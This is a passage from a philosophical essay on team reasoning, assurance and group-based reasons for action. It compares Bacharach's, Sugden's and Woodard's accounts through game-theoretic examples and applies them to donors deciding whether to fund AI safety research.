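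Bacharach and Sugden may draw too sharp a contrast between identification that happens to people and identification they choose. Blomberg and Petersson suggest that people can't directly choose the perspective from which they see a decision, any more than they can choose whether an embarrassing memory from twenty years ago feels recent. But someone who knows that the duck-rabbit drawing can be seen either way can learn to switch easily between the two. If people have similar indirect control over identification, it makes sense to ask whether they ought to use it.

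### Whether anyone ought to identify

Susan Hurley proposes that people should choose the unit of agency that best realizes their goals. On this view, whether to identify with a group would be a question of rationality. Whether the proposal works depends on whose goals count. Gold and Colman consider two answers and argue that neither makes identification a requirement of instrumental rationality, which concerns how well an agent pursues the goals it already has.

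Gold worries that nothing obviously gives an individual's own goals priority over a group's. The fact that individuals make the choices does not seem enough to give their goals priority. Strictly speaking, the one who chooses is a person at a particular moment, who may not want what she wants at other times. A student deciding this evening whether to go out may care little about next week's exam. If the chooser's goals had priority, the student's wishes this evening would outrank the interests of her life as a whole, and few people believe that.

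The standard could instead be a goal that belongs to nobody in particular, such as making things go as well as possible for everyone. In cooperative utilitarianism, a theory of this kind by the philosopher Donald Regan, each person ought to join with whoever else is cooperating to bring about the best consequences they can. Gold and Colman accept that a utilitarian could use this goal to decide which team to belong to. But she would already have adopted a moral goal, and philosophers since Plato have looked for a satisfactory proof that a rational agent must adopt one.

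Many donors to AI safety have already adopted such a goal, so the missing proof isn't a problem for them. Another difficulty is Nicholas Bardsley's observation, quoted by Gold and Colman, that someone who asks whether to think in terms of "I" or "we" is already asking as an "I". A player in Hi-Lo who decides as an individual whether to become a team reasoner has to predict the result. Team reasoning will lead her to choose high, which benefits her only if the other player also chooses high. She therefore needs the same prediction she couldn't make before, and deciding how to reason becomes another coordination problem.

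Others have looked for a requirement to identify with a group but admit that they lack an argument for it. Elizabeth Anderson holds that people morally ought to identify with a community that includes all their narrower ones, which she equates with Kant's Kingdom of Ends, but she concedes that she can't show this is rationally required. David Gauthier holds that rational players will aim for results that are efficient and fair to everyone. His defence is that people could accept this practice as part of a society that benefits them all, but he grants that he hasn't yet connected that defence to rational choice.

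Gold and Colman conclude that any requirement to identify with a group must come from something other than instrumental rationality, and they think morality is the more promising source. If Regan is right, a utilitarian donor ought to identify with all of humanity, not just the people who work on AI safety.

Blomberg and Petersson doubt that morality avoids the problem so easily. In their main example, a fire has trapped one child in one room and two children in another. Two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, reach the building from opposite sides and can't communicate. They can save the children in a room only if they both go to it. Saving the two children is the best they can do. But if Agnetha reasons only as an individual, it doesn't follow that she ought to go to the room with two children, because if Benny is going to the other room, she ought to go there and help him save one. Agnetha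 and Benny can therefore know what they morally ought to do as a pair without either knowing what to do as an individual. Blomberg and Petersson conclude that moral reasoning presupposes a unit of agency, just as instrumental reasoning does.

Agnetha could treat Benny's choice as a coin toss, which favours the room with two children just as a random guess favours high in Hi-Lo. But if she knows that Benny will reason the same way, she knows which room he will choose, so she can't also believe that he is equally likely to choose either. The philosopher Stephanie Collins thinks that rescuers can start from even odds and work up to a justified belief that the others will do their part in the best plan. If so, morality can simply require people to use whichever kind of reasoning gets the best results. Blomberg and Petersson reply that Collins's account either involves contradictory beliefs or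 describes a psychological process that may not be rational. Readers who think a sensible hunch about Benny is good enough will probably side with Collins.

The perspectives can also conflict. In another version of the fire, Agnetha and Benny can each save one child alone or save three together. Some moral views allow people to give extra weight to what they achieve themselves. On such a view, Agnetha may save the one child she is sure of, but from the pair's perspective she must do her part in saving the three. A donor who values being the one who helps is in a similar position when she chooses between bednets and a joint project that may fail. Blomberg and Petersson believe there is no neutral standpoint from which to settle such conflicts. José Luis Bermúdez has proposed that fairness provides one, because a person can compare the "I" and "we" frames by asking which leads to a fairer result.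 Blomberg and Petersson reply that fairness has no bearing on a case like the original fire, where the neighbours have nothing to divide. It may matter more for donors, who have a cost to share.

Blomberg and Petersson nevertheless think that Agnetha and Benny together have an obligation to save the two children. On their account, a group has such an obligation if the action brings about the morally best available outcome, the members are able to do it together, and each is able to take the group's perspective in that situation and reason from it. The members need not actually take that perspective. They compare this to a promise, which binds a person who is able to remember it even when she forgets it.

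Anne Schwenkenbecher, whose account is otherwise close to Blomberg and Petersson's, holds that each neighbour must also have an obligation to think in terms of "we". Blomberg and Petersson consider this too strong. If Agnetha knows that Benny is already reasoning as a team member and heading for the two children, she can work out as an individual that she should go there too. She then has no duty to think as "we", but the pair still have their shared obligation.

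People must have the capacity in their actual circumstances. Passengers in a subway car who could together stop an assault share a small space and can talk to one another, so they can easily start thinking as a group. People picked at random from the world's population don't acquire a shared obligation just because each of them could identify with some group or other. Blomberg and Petersson are somewhat sceptical about extending conclusions from small cases to problems like global warming. Agnetha and Benny each know who the other is, what each has to do and that neither can succeed alone, and they have no other emergency to deal with, but a donor to AI safety can count on almost none of this.

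Even where donors share an obligation, it would not follow that Shivani must identify with them. Blomberg and Petersson find it plausible only that each member of such a group has some obligation to do her part if the others do theirs.

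## Assurance that others reason the same way

Sugden thinks a team member takes on something close to an obligation to do her part if the others do theirs. She is ready to act with the others toward the group's objective, but she hasn't agreed to pursue it alone. If the nine other donors buy bednets, she has no reason as a team member to send the research institute her $10,000.

In simple team reasoning, each member automatically has assurance that the others will reach the same conclusion. As Gold and Sugden point out, the premises are common knowledge, so if the conclusion follows for one member it follows for all, and each can work this out. But that holds only if every rational person accepts the reasoning as valid, which Sugden doesn't assume. He treats team reasoning as a rule of inference that many people happen to endorse, without claiming that it is "really" valid. A perfectly rational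 member therefore might not use it, and the others need some reason to think that she does.

Sugden also wants to allow for reciprocity. *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (Sugden 2014) describes a game in which two players get 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gets 2. Cooperating adds 1 to the players' total whatever the other does, so a player who simply wants the highest total should cooperate even with someone who is almost certain to defect. Bacharach's team reasoner would do so, but Sugden's would not, because Sugden is trying to explain cooperation for mutual benefit, and a player doesn't benefit when her partner takes advantage of her. Gold notes that Sugden's team reasoners therefore don't maximize the group's expected payoff when they are unsure of one another.

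### Reasons to believe

Sugden defines assurance using an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, which Robin Cubitt and Sugden reconstructed in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003). A person has *reason to believe* a proposition if she can infer it from propositions she accepts as true, using rules of inference she accepts as valid. If she accepts that the library closes on public holidays and that Monday is a public holiday, she has reason to believe that the library will be closed on Monday, even if she hasn't drawn that conclusion. She can also have reason to believe something false.

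A group has *common reason to believe* a proposition if every member has reason to believe it, every member has reason to believe that every member has reason to believe it, and so on without end. This endless list is less of a problem here than it is for common knowledge. Vromen (2023) explains in *Reasoning with reasons* that reasons to believe are not mental states, so nobody has to hold infinitely many thoughts.

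One public event can support the whole list. Vromen quotes an example of Robert Stalnaker's in which a goat walks into a room. Suppose Ann is there, sees the goat and sees that Bob is facing it. She then has reason to believe that he has reason to believe there is a goat. If she also has reason to believe that Bob reasons as she does, she has reason to believe that he can conclude the same about her. Each further level repeats this inference and needs no new evidence. Lewis called such an event a basis for common knowledge, though he later regretted the term "common knowledge" because what people have reason to believe may not be knowledge, or even true.

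Bozdag and Roy (2025) argue in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* that people can have common reason to believe something without having common knowledge of it. They use a case of Harvey Lederman's, in which two contestants on a game show can see each other and a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. If both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm, they win $1,000 each, but anyone who presses alone pays $100. Neither can judge heights exactly, and we can suppose the margin of error is 10 cm. For all one contestant knows, the mast looks 290 cm tall to the other, who would then think that it might look 280 cm tall to the first, and so on. After twenty steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than that, even though it plainly is. But being unable to rule out a shorter mast is different from having a reason to believe that the mast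 is shorter. At every level, the contestants still have reason to believe that it is taller than 100 cm. Sugden's theory therefore requires something that people with ordinary eyesight could have.

Premises about the members' own choices need more care. Suppose two people have played the Prisoner's Dilemma many times and have always cooperated. Each has reason to believe that the other will cooperate again. But if they reasoned from *common* reason to believe that both will cooperate, each would be assuming that she will cooperate, which is what she is trying to decide.

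Gold and Sugden avoid this with *reciprocal reason to believe*. Each member has reason to believe that every other member has some property, such as being about to cooperate. Each also has reason to believe that every other member has reason to believe this about everyone except himself, and so on. A player's own choice comes up at the second level, where she has reason to believe that the other player has reason to expect her to cooperate. But this concerns the other player's evidence, and she can accept it while still asking whether to cooperate.

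### The five premises

Gold and Sugden call Sugden's version mutually assured team reasoning. For a member of a group S with objective U, it runs:

1. I belong to S.
2. I identify with S and acknowledge U as its objective.
3. Members of S have reciprocal reason to believe that each of them identifies with S and acknowledges U as its objective.
4. Members of S have reciprocal reason to believe that each of them endorses mutually assured team reasoning and acts on it.
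5. Members of S have common reason to believe that profile A gives a higher U than any other.

The member concludes: I should do my part in A.

For the ten donors, membership only means being one of the ten. To identify with the group, a donor must see the ten as a single agent and accept that its aim is to save as many lives as possible. She also needs evidence that the other nine do the same. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes Sugden's proposal that a team exists to the extent that its members take themselves to be members, so without that evidence she can't tell whether there is a team to act with.

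The premise about endorsement is more demanding, because one of the nine might think of the donors as "us" but prefer to decide for himself, or approve of team reasoning and then fail to act on it. The last premise requires everyone to have reason to believe that ten gifts to the institute would do more good than any other combination. This reason can be common, not just reciprocal, because the premise concerns how good the combinations are and does not depend on what anyone will choose.

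In larger groups, members may be unable to work out which profile is best. Sugden gives the example of informal conventions about who gives way on the roads. Drivers could not discover these by thinking about optimal traffic management, and the conventions may not be optimal. In his 2014 version, he therefore replaces the best profile with a *mutually beneficial practice*. Each member must do better under the practice than she could guarantee herself whatever the others did, and every part of the group must gain from the participation of the rest. Each member must also have reason to expect the others to follow the practice.

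This change makes the theory more realistic but less useful for finding the best plan. When the ten donors care only about lives saved, everyone buying bednets and everyone funding the institute are both mutually beneficial practices, because either saves more than the 2.5 lives that one donor can guarantee alone. Donors who are used to buying bednets, and have reason to expect one another to continue, would conclude that they should continue. Likewise, two Hi-Lo players with a history of choosing low would keep choosing low.

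### Why the reasoning is not circular

Reasoning as "we" includes the premise that others endorse this same form of reasoning, so it may seem that nobody could use it until somebody else already had.

Gold and Sugden answer with an analogy to international treaties that come into effect only when a certain number of states have ratified them. A state that ratifies early is committed from then on, but it doesn't have to act until enough others have joined. This isn't circular, because a state can ratify without knowing whether the treaty will ever come into effect. Similarly, a donor can endorse mutually assured team reasoning before she knows whether its premises are true. The other donors can then discover that she has endorsed it and use that fact in their own reasoning.

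The economist Nicholas Bardsley finds a similar self-reference in the intentions of two cooks, Jones and Smith, making a sauce. Jones intends to stir, as his part of their stirring and pouring, in circumstances where both have "this very intention".

The treaty analogy is looser in one respect, because a treaty needs only enough states, whereas the formal premise covers every member of S. If the asteroid operators have reason to believe that even one of the five million rejects team reasoning, the conclusion no longer follows for anybody. In the 2014 paper, Sugden writes of assurance that "sufficient" others will take part, but his formal premise still refers to each player.

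The willing members can sometimes get round this by forming a smaller group. In another of Sugden's games, three drivers are stuck in the same snowdrift. Digging a way out costs 6, split equally among those who dig, and is worth 4 to each driver. If all three dig, each gains 2. If only two dig, they gain 1 each and the third gains 4. That isn't a mutually beneficial practice for the three, because the third driver contributes nothing. But the other two can take his idleness as given and cooperate as a pair.

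### Where assurance comes from

Gold and Sugden allow for two sources of assurance, which are public commitment, as in the exchanges Margaret Gilbert describes, and repeated experience of a practice. Suppose people in some population generally give directions to strangers who ask. They have made no promises and may never see the strangers again. Each of them might still take the practice as evidence that the others identify with the group, endorse team reasoning, and have reason to believe that helping is best for everyone.

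Experience of a practice seems to me weaker evidence of how people reason than an announcement is. A donor who announces that she will do her part if the others do theirs may be lying, but she has described the right commitment. Someone who gives a stranger directions might be a team reasoner, or he might be kind or enjoy showing how well he knows the city. Strangers who have received good directions a hundred times can confidently predict that the next person will help, but they know much less about why.

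### Prediction without assurance

Sugden's 2014 version has separate premises for what people will do and how they reason. He uses a trust game to explain why he needs both. Ann can keep her money, in which case she and Bob both get 0, or send it to Bob. If she sends it, Bob can return a share, so they get 2 each, or keep everything, so he gets 5 and she loses 1.

Suppose Bob knows that Ann has sent the money, and he accepts the principle that people should do their part in a mutually beneficial practice whenever they can expect the others to do theirs. He would then return her share without asking why she sent it. Sugden considers this principle morally intelligible, but it doesn't capture the idea that Bob is repaying Ann's trust. For that, Bob needs to see her sending the money as her part of something they are doing together.

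A theory of kindness doesn't explain trust either. The economist Matthew Rabin proposed that people like to reward those who treat them kindly, and he defined kindness as giving something up for another person's benefit. If Ann is sure that Bob will return her share, she expects to gain 2 by sending the money, so she gives nothing up. Bob then has no kindness to reward and keeps the money. Sugden finds it paradoxical that complete trust should undermine itself in this way.

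Someone who cares only about results can often decide what to do by predicting what others will do. A donor who maximizes expected value needs to know only how likely the nine others are to fund the institute, not why they would. A prediction isn't enough for an asteroid operator who ignores small probabilities, because she sees no benefit in her own shot even when she is certain that everyone else will fire. She needs a further principle that gives her a reason to fire, and mutually assured team reasoning could be one.

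Roth (2014), in *Team Reasoning and Shared Intention*, objects that assurance threatens to make team reasoning unnecessary. If a Hi-Lo player has evidence that her partner is a team reasoner, she has evidence that he will choose high. She can then conclude by ordinary individual reasoning that she should choose high too, although the game was supposed to show that individual reasoning isn't enough. The objection seems right for Hi-Lo, and for the institute if the donors maximize expected value. But it doesn't extend to the operators who ignore small probabilities, or to the trust game, where a self-interested Bob does better by keeping the money however well he understands Ann's reasoning.

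### When everyone is willing but nobody knows

Gold observes that a person can endorse team reasoning without having assurance. Suppose all ten donors are in this position. Each has read about mutually assured team reasoning, endorsed it and come to think of the ten as "us", but none has told the others, and they have no history of acting together.

All ten are willing to fund the institute if the others are. But none of them has reason to believe that the others are willing, so none can conclude that she should give. Each has to decide as an individual instead, and because she has no reason to expect the other nine to fund the institute, she will probably buy bednets. Together they will save 25 lives when they could have saved 50.

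Telling the donors privately would not be enough. Suppose the institute's director writes to each of the ten donors in confidence to say that the other nine have endorsed team reasoning, and each thinks that she alone received a letter. Each then has reason to believe that the others endorse it, but also that they know nothing about one another and will therefore buy bednets. An announcement to all ten in the same room would solve the problem because each donor would see that the others had heard it too.

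A donor might also reason from her own case. The argument for team reasoning persuaded her, so she may infer that it persuaded people like her. Whether this gives her reason to believe that it did depends on the rules of inference she accepts. If all ten donors accept a rule that permits this inference, and have reason to believe that the others do, they might have assurance, although one person's reaction is weak evidence about nine other people.

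Roth agrees that people need some warrant for counting on one another. If a sofa is too heavy for one person, nobody can rationally intend to lift one end without warrant for thinking that somebody else will lift the other. But he argues that, if team reasoning is a distinct and rational way of thinking, this warrant can't rest on evidence. Anyone who reasons as a team member is entitled to presume that the others do too, unless the evidence suggests that they won't cooperate. On this view, all ten donors may fund the institute.

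Roth's argument is for people who already find it obvious that choosing high is rational and that individual reasoning can't explain why. In Hi-Lo, the presumption is also nearly always correct, since almost everyone chooses high. It is riskier for the institute's donors. If a donor were the only one of the ten to endorse team reasoning, she would have the same evidence as she has in this case, so she would make the same presumption and waste money that could have saved 2.5 lives. If the donors can easily ask one another, it seems better to insist on evidence, as Sugden does. If they can't, insisting on it may prevent the institute from saving the 25 extra lives.

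## What to do when only some members join

Each of Sugden's ten donors needs assurance about all the others, so a donor who doubts even one goes back to deciding alone. Bacharach wanted a theory for the common situation in which some members don't think of the group as "us", or nobody can tell how many do.

Gold and Sugden use S for the group that the reasoner identifies with, and T, the team, for the members of S who actually identify with it. If a singer thinks of her 40-person choir as a single agent, but only 25 of the 40 see it that way, then S has 40 members and T has 25.

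The 25 identify with the whole choir, S, rather than just with one another, because in Bacharach's theory people have to identify with a group before there is a team. U is also still the objective of S, so the 25 want the concert to go well for the whole choir.

### When members know who is out

Bacharach used the name *restricted team reasoning* for cases in which the team knows that certain people won't join. Gold and Sugden's schema for a member of the team runs:

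1. I belong to T.
2. Every member of T identifies with S, and this is common knowledge in T.
3. Every member of T wants U to be as high as possible, and this is common knowledge in T.
4. Given what the non-members do, one profile for T gives a higher U than any other, and this is common knowledge in T.

The member concludes: I should do my part in that profile.

Suppose ten farmers could repair a sea wall. The job takes at least seven people, a repaired wall is worth 100 to the ten of them together, and each person who turns up loses 5 whether or not the repair succeeds. If three farmers have said they won't come, the other seven should go, for a net gain of 65. If four have refused, the other six should stay at home. Regan's cooperative utilitarianism is restricted team reasoning with all of humanity as S and the cooperative utilitarians as T.

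The team needs to know who has not joined and what those people will do. Gold reports that Bacharach preferred a more general theory because people often know neither.

### When members know only the odds

In *circumspect team reasoning*, each member of S joins the team T with probability ω (omega), independently of the others. The team chooses a *protocol*, which assigns an action to every member of S, although only those who join T will follow it. Each team member should do her part in the protocol with the highest expected U, given how non-members behave.

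Members of T may not know who the other members are, so they can't have ordinary common knowledge. Gold and Sugden replace it with a conditional kind, in which each member knows that if someone else is a member, that person knows the premises too, and so on. They compare this to an underground political organization whose members each know only a few others. Everyone takes the same oath on joining, so each member knows what the others have sworn without knowing who they are.

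Take the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the pair's payoff is 8 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 6 if neither does. A player who doesn't identify with the pair reasons alone and defects. Both players join with probability ω², exactly one joins with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither joins with probability (1 − ω)². The protocol "both cooperate" is therefore worth

8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 4ω² − 2ω + 6.

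"Both defect" is worth 6. "Both cooperate" is worth 2ω(2ω − 1) more than that, which is a gain only if ω is greater than one half. A protocol that assigns cooperation to just one player is worth 6 − ω, so it never beats mutual defection. A team reasoner should therefore cooperate if ω is above one half and defect if it is below. At ω = 0.9 cooperation is worth 7.44, and at ω = 0.25 it is worth 5.75.

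A player who knows that she has joined might object that this sum includes cases in which she hasn't. If ω is 0.4, she calculates that cooperation gives 8 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6, an average of 6.2, which is better than 6. But among a hundred pairs who follow the protocol, both players join in 16 pairs, which gain 2 each, and only one player joins in 48, which lose 1 each. The hundred pairs therefore lose 16 overall. The player gets a better result because she counts every successful pair twice, once from each side. Bacharach's theory evaluates the protocol before anyone knows who has joined, which seems right for a rule meant to serve the group.

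If the group does at least as well with one cooperator as with none, the protocol "both cooperate" is best whenever the chance ω that each person joins is above zero. Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, give an example in which two people each choose between working hard and doing the minimum. Their average payoff is 3 if both work hard, 2 if one does and 1 if neither does. Asking both to work hard has an expected value of 1 + 2ω, or about 1.67 when ω is one-third. At the same ω, asking only one has an expected value of 1.33, and asking neither has a value of 1.

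Bacharach thought circumspect reasoning could explain why about half of the players in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments cooperate and the rest defect: the cooperators are those to whom the we-frame occurred. This explanation is harder to sustain when lone cooperation hurts the pair. Suppose the payoff to the pair is 8 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 6 if neither does. If 45% of players identified with the pair and knew that figure, they should defect too, and nobody would cooperate.

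### Work that needs a minimum number

Now suppose each of the ten farmers joins with probability ω, and those who don't join stay at home. The table compares asking everyone to come with asking nobody, which is worth 0.

| ω | Chance that at least seven come | Expected cost | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 88% | 40 | 48 |
| 0.6 | 38% | 30 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 25 | −8 |

The plan breaks even when ω is between 0.55 and 0.56. If ω falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the expected number of workers falls by less than half, but the chance of success falls to a fifth of its previous value.

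The best number of farmers to ask depends on how likely they are to follow instructions. If all ten are certain to follow them, the team should send only seven, which is worth 65 rather than 50. But if ω is 0.8, all seven come only 21% of the time, and the plan loses 7 on average. Asking eight is worth 18, asking nine is worth 38 and asking all ten is worth 48, because the extra farmers can make up for those who stay at home. Simple team reasoning also gives no answer when several profiles tie for best, as the 120 ways of choosing seven farmers out of ten do. Asking all ten avoids this problem because there is only one way to do it.

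At ω = 0.5, a farmer who reasons alone can reach a different answer from the team. If she expects each of the other nine to come with probability one half, she has a 16% chance of being the decisive seventh worker. That chance is worth 16, more than the 5 she loses by going, so she should go. Yet the ten would do better on average if they abandoned the plan. The two altruists in the Prisoner's Dilemma face the same problem when each thinks the other will cooperate with a probability between one quarter and one half. Each should cooperate if she takes the other's behavior as given, but a team can change the plan for both.

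### Attempts that can succeed alone

Some joint efforts don't need a minimum number of participants. Suppose ten thousand laboratories could each test a different compound against a deadly virus, and each test has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a cure. If they all run their tests, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or about 99%. If only a tenth take part, the chance is about 39%.

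Low participation therefore makes the group less likely to succeed, but it gives a willing laboratory more reason to go ahead. When every laboratory takes part, one more test hardly matters, because another laboratory has almost certainly found a cure already. When only a tenth take part, the same test adds about ninety times as much to the chance of success. A farmer who hears that few others are coming, by contrast, should probably stay at home.

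A laboratory that identifies with all ten thousand, but expects only a thousand to join, can't credit its plan with the 99% chance of success. Its plan covers only T, which has a 39% chance if the others do nothing. T adds far less if the nine thousand non-members, hoping to sell a cure, test their compounds anyway. They would succeed about 98.9% of the time without T, and T's thousand tests raise this to 99.3%, a difference of less than half a percentage point.

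The same correction applies to Shivani. If she ignores probabilities below Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768, the $1 billion in Kosonen's example is enough to count, because it lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. But if only half of the money belongs to people who would join her in a common plan, their half lowers the probability by 1 in 200,000, which she ignores. Team members must control at least 69% of the money to reach the threshold. But this conclusion is very sensitive to the estimate of the risk. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% rather than 0.1%, a tenth of the money is enough.

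Restricted and circumspect team reasoning therefore both suggest that other people count only if they too are willing to set aside their discounting. Kosonen left this question open. A team reasoner may replace her own probability with T's, but not with the probability that S would have if everyone joined.

### Where the odds come from

All these calculations take ω as given. In Bacharach's theory, a person who sees a problem as one "for us" also gains some sense of how likely others are to see it that way, so ω becomes common knowledge among those who share the frame. This is plausible for two people looking at the same small table of payoffs, but much less so for thousands of people who have never met.

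Models of this kind assume that everyone starts with the same probabilities, an assumption Pacuit and Roy call controversial. Its defenders argue that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities, but the members of a large group have different information. Someone who works among committed colleagues will tend to estimate a higher ω than someone who reads about the cause at home.

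Disagreement about ω can ruin a plan even when most people have joined. Suppose the true ω for the farmers is 0.8, but five of the ten believe it is 0.5. Those five will conclude that the repair isn't worth attempting, even if they identify with the group as strongly as the rest. At most five people then turn up, so the wall can't be repaired, and the farmers lose 20 on average instead of gaining 48.

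People can also misjudge a group they belong to. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that effective altruists' predictions of which causes their community favors differed from the community's own answers. Willingness to join a common plan differs from opinions about causes, but it is probably even harder for others to see.

*Simulation of Group Agency* (Noichl and Marx, 2023) describes a computer model in which each team reasoner estimates ω and revises that estimate as it plays. Behavior is a poor guide to ω in this model. Choosing high in Hi-Lo doesn't show that a player is a team reasoner, because an individual reasoner who picks at random will often choose high too. Cooperation in the model's Prisoner's Dilemma is clear evidence of a team reasoner, because the individual reasoners there always defect. Outside the model, cooperation could also come from kindness.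 Defection is ambiguous even within the model, because a team reasoner who thinks ω is too low will also defect.

This traps a group whose members all identify with it but believe that few others do. They will all hold back, and each will take the others' holding back as confirmation. The simulated agents can escape because they sometimes try a different estimate and see whether it gives better results. They are looking for good results rather than the true ω, so they may settle for any value that works. A donor with one large gift to make can't learn through repeated trials.

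The people who stay out of T may also be reasoning as members of another team rather than alone. Bacharach (1999) allows for several teams, with a probability that a given person reasons for each. A researcher might act as a member of her laboratory or her country instead of the team trying to prevent a catastrophe. In that case ω is the chance that she reasons for the prevention team, and predicting what she will do if she doesn't requires knowing what the other team wants.

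### When people join together

The assumption that people join independently is easier to relax. Pacuit and Roy describe Bacharach's general model, which allows any pattern of probabilities over who joins. A shared influence, such as a speech that all the farmers hear, could make them likely to join or stay out together.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players average 8 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 6 if neither does, each player joins the team with probability ω = 0.5. If they join independently, the cooperative protocol gives them an average of 6, the same as defecting. If they always join or stay out together, it gives them 7. If exactly one joins every time, it gives them 5. Since ω is the same in all three cases, a team can't choose between cooperating and defecting from ω alone.

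Whether it helps for members to all join or all stay out depends on the task. If the farmers always act alike and ω is 0.5, the repair is worth 25 instead of −8, because they never waste effort with only half the workforce. At ω = 0.8, acting alike makes the plan slightly worse, 40 instead of 48, since independent farmers will usually reach seven anyway. The laboratories do far worse if they act alike. If there is a one-in-ten chance that all of them join and a nine-in-ten chance that none do, they find a cure about 10% of the time, compared with 39% when each decides independently.

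When people tend to join together, a member's state of mind is also evidence about the others. Suppose that each farmer joins with probability 0.9 after a good speech and 0.1 after a bad one, and that the two kinds of speech are equally common. Overall, ω is 0.5. But a farmer who thinks "we should repair the wall" has probably heard a good speech, so she should put the chance that any given neighbor has joined at 82%.

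### Acting without assurance

Unlike simple team reasoning, restricted and circumspect reasoning give no assurance about the whole of S. They prescribe actions only for members of T, so a member can count only on the others in T. In the extreme case, a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma knows that she is the only one who identifies with the pair. If one cooperator is better for the pair than none, restricted reasoning requires her to cooperate while the other player free-rides.

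Gold uses such cases to compare Bacharach with Sugden. Bacharach's team reasoner can be "suckered", meaning that she cooperates and the other player defects. With payoffs of 8, 5 and 6 and an ω of 0.9, she cooperates, and her partner defects one time in ten. If one cooperator is better for the pair than none, she would rather be suckered than defect. Bacharach thought identification could explain why people in nationalist movements are ready to die for the cause.

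Sugden's theory requires mutual advantage and assurance, so it rules out both the sacrifice and the risk. Under his theory, players who are only 90% sure of each other don't team reason, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma they defect.

In Noichl and Marx's simulations, a higher proportion of Prisoner's Dilemmas favored individual reasoners, who could exploit team reasoners without risking exploitation themselves. Team reasoners did better when there were many coordination games, but they lost that advantage when individual reasoners could also learn how many team reasoners there were. Even so, in nearly every mix of games, a higher share of team reasoners raised the average payoff of both kinds of agent.

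The theories differ greatly in the sea wall case. At ω = 0.8, all ten farmers join only about 11% of the time. Bacharach's farmers go to work anyway and gain 48 on average, while Sugden's stay at home unless they can find out who is willing. If asking takes little effort, the farmers should ask under either theory. Once they know who has joined, they can send exactly seven if at least seven have joined, and otherwise nobody, which raises the average gain from 48 to 57. The willing farmers then lose nothing by demanding assurance, as Sugden's theory requires, provided they can regroup without the others.

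Bacharach's theory seems to me the better fit for donors to AI safety when they can't ask whether others will give. A donor who wants humanity to survive risks wasting a gift that could have bought bednets, but circumspect reasoning already accounts for that loss. She isn't being exploited when someone else keeps their money, because she wasn't giving in exchange for anything. Sugden's theory better suits people who would feel cheated if they did their part alone. Both theories treat only willing people as partners in the plan, whereas the philosopher Christopher Woodard thinks a person can have a reason to play her part even when the others are unwilling to play theirs.

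## Whether a reason to do one's part needs willing partners

Suppose nine of the ten farmers have refused to repair the sea wall, and the tenth still thinks that all ten should. Her work alone would achieve nothing, so any reason for her to turn up must come from what the ten could do together. In *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, Woodard (2003) calls this a group-based reason, in contrast to an individual-based reason, which comes from the consequences of a person's own act. Most philosophers who believe in group-based reasons also accept a *willingness requirement*: a person has a group-based reason to do her part only if enough of the others are willing to do theirs. Regan's and Hurley's theories both include this requirement, so they imply that the tenth farmer has no group-based reason to turn up.

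The argument for the requirement is that without it, people would act recklessly on plans that nobody else will carry out. Even if a country would be slightly better off driving on the other side of the road, a motorist who switched sides on her own tomorrow would probably kill someone. Mutually assured team reasoning guards against this by requiring assurance that the others will join in, and circumspect team reasoning does so by allowing for the chance that they won't.

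### George the chemist

Woodard's main counterexample comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George has just qualified as a chemist and has a young family to support. The only job he can find is developing chemical weapons, which he abhors. If he turns it down, another chemist will take it and do it just as well, so his refusal would cost his family an income without slowing the research.

Woodard thinks it would be rational for George to refuse. The best thing the chemists could do together is to stop this research, and refusing is George's part in that. He therefore has a group-based reason to refuse even though the other chemists are happy to do the work. If this explanation is right, the willingness requirement is false.

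But Woodard also gives a different explanation, that George would be taking part in a wicked group action if he accepted. The weapons program is real and its staff are willing, so a defender of the requirement can agree that George should keep out of it. This reason doesn't apply to donors, since Shivani doesn't join anything wicked when she buys bednets. A group-based reason to fund AI safety would have to come from the good that donors could do together.

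The leading example in Woodard's (2017) *Three Conceptions of Group-Based Reasons* is a voter called Sereeta, who is closer to a donor. She votes for the Purple Party although she knows it will lose and doesn't expect her vote to influence anybody. Her reason is that the voters could elect the party, that this would be best, and that voting for it is her part. Many people do vote for hopeless candidates, or cut their carbon emissions without expecting others to follow. Woodard thinks philosophers should take such people at their word, though he grants that other explanations are always possible. Sereeta may, for instance, simply like to stand up for what she believes.

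### Plans that stay unfinished

Woodard argues that a moratorium that will never happen can still give George a reason to act, though this may seem odd. Unrealized possibilities often affect the value of real acts. For example, taking an umbrella is worth less if the rain would have missed you anyway. George's refusal is also a real part of the moratorium, even if the other parts never happen.

The umbrella example is of limited help because the umbrella's owner could have left it at home, whereas George can't bring about a moratorium. Woodard answers with the case of someone deciding whether to volunteer for six months. She may predict that she will sometimes lack the motivation, which may weaken her reasons for committing herself, but volunteering is still an option because she could do it. Woodard treats groups the same way, so a moratorium is an option for the chemists if each of them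 could refuse the work, whether or not they are willing to.

Woodard admits that the volunteer's thinking can affect whether she keeps going, while George's thinking has no effect on the other chemists. He doesn't think this difference matters, because a prediction about what people will do has no bearing on what they could do. But the volunteer can choose the whole six months and George can't choose for the whole profession, so this reply will satisfy only those who already accept that George should consider the chemists' options as well as his own.

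### Two kinds of reason at once

Many people who accept the willingness requirement assume that each decision has only one unit of agency, so a person reasons either as an individual or as a group member. On that assumption, group-based reasons must include a safeguard against recklessness. Woodard drops the assumption. The motorist may have a group-based reason to switch sides, but she has a far stronger individual-based reason not to kill anyone, so she should stay where she is. In another of Williams's cases, Pedro is about to kill twenty captives but will spare nineteen if Jim shoots one. Woodard allows that Jim has a group-based reason not to shoot, but thinks the lives he could save matter much more. Woodard thinks the group-based reason is stronger in George's case.

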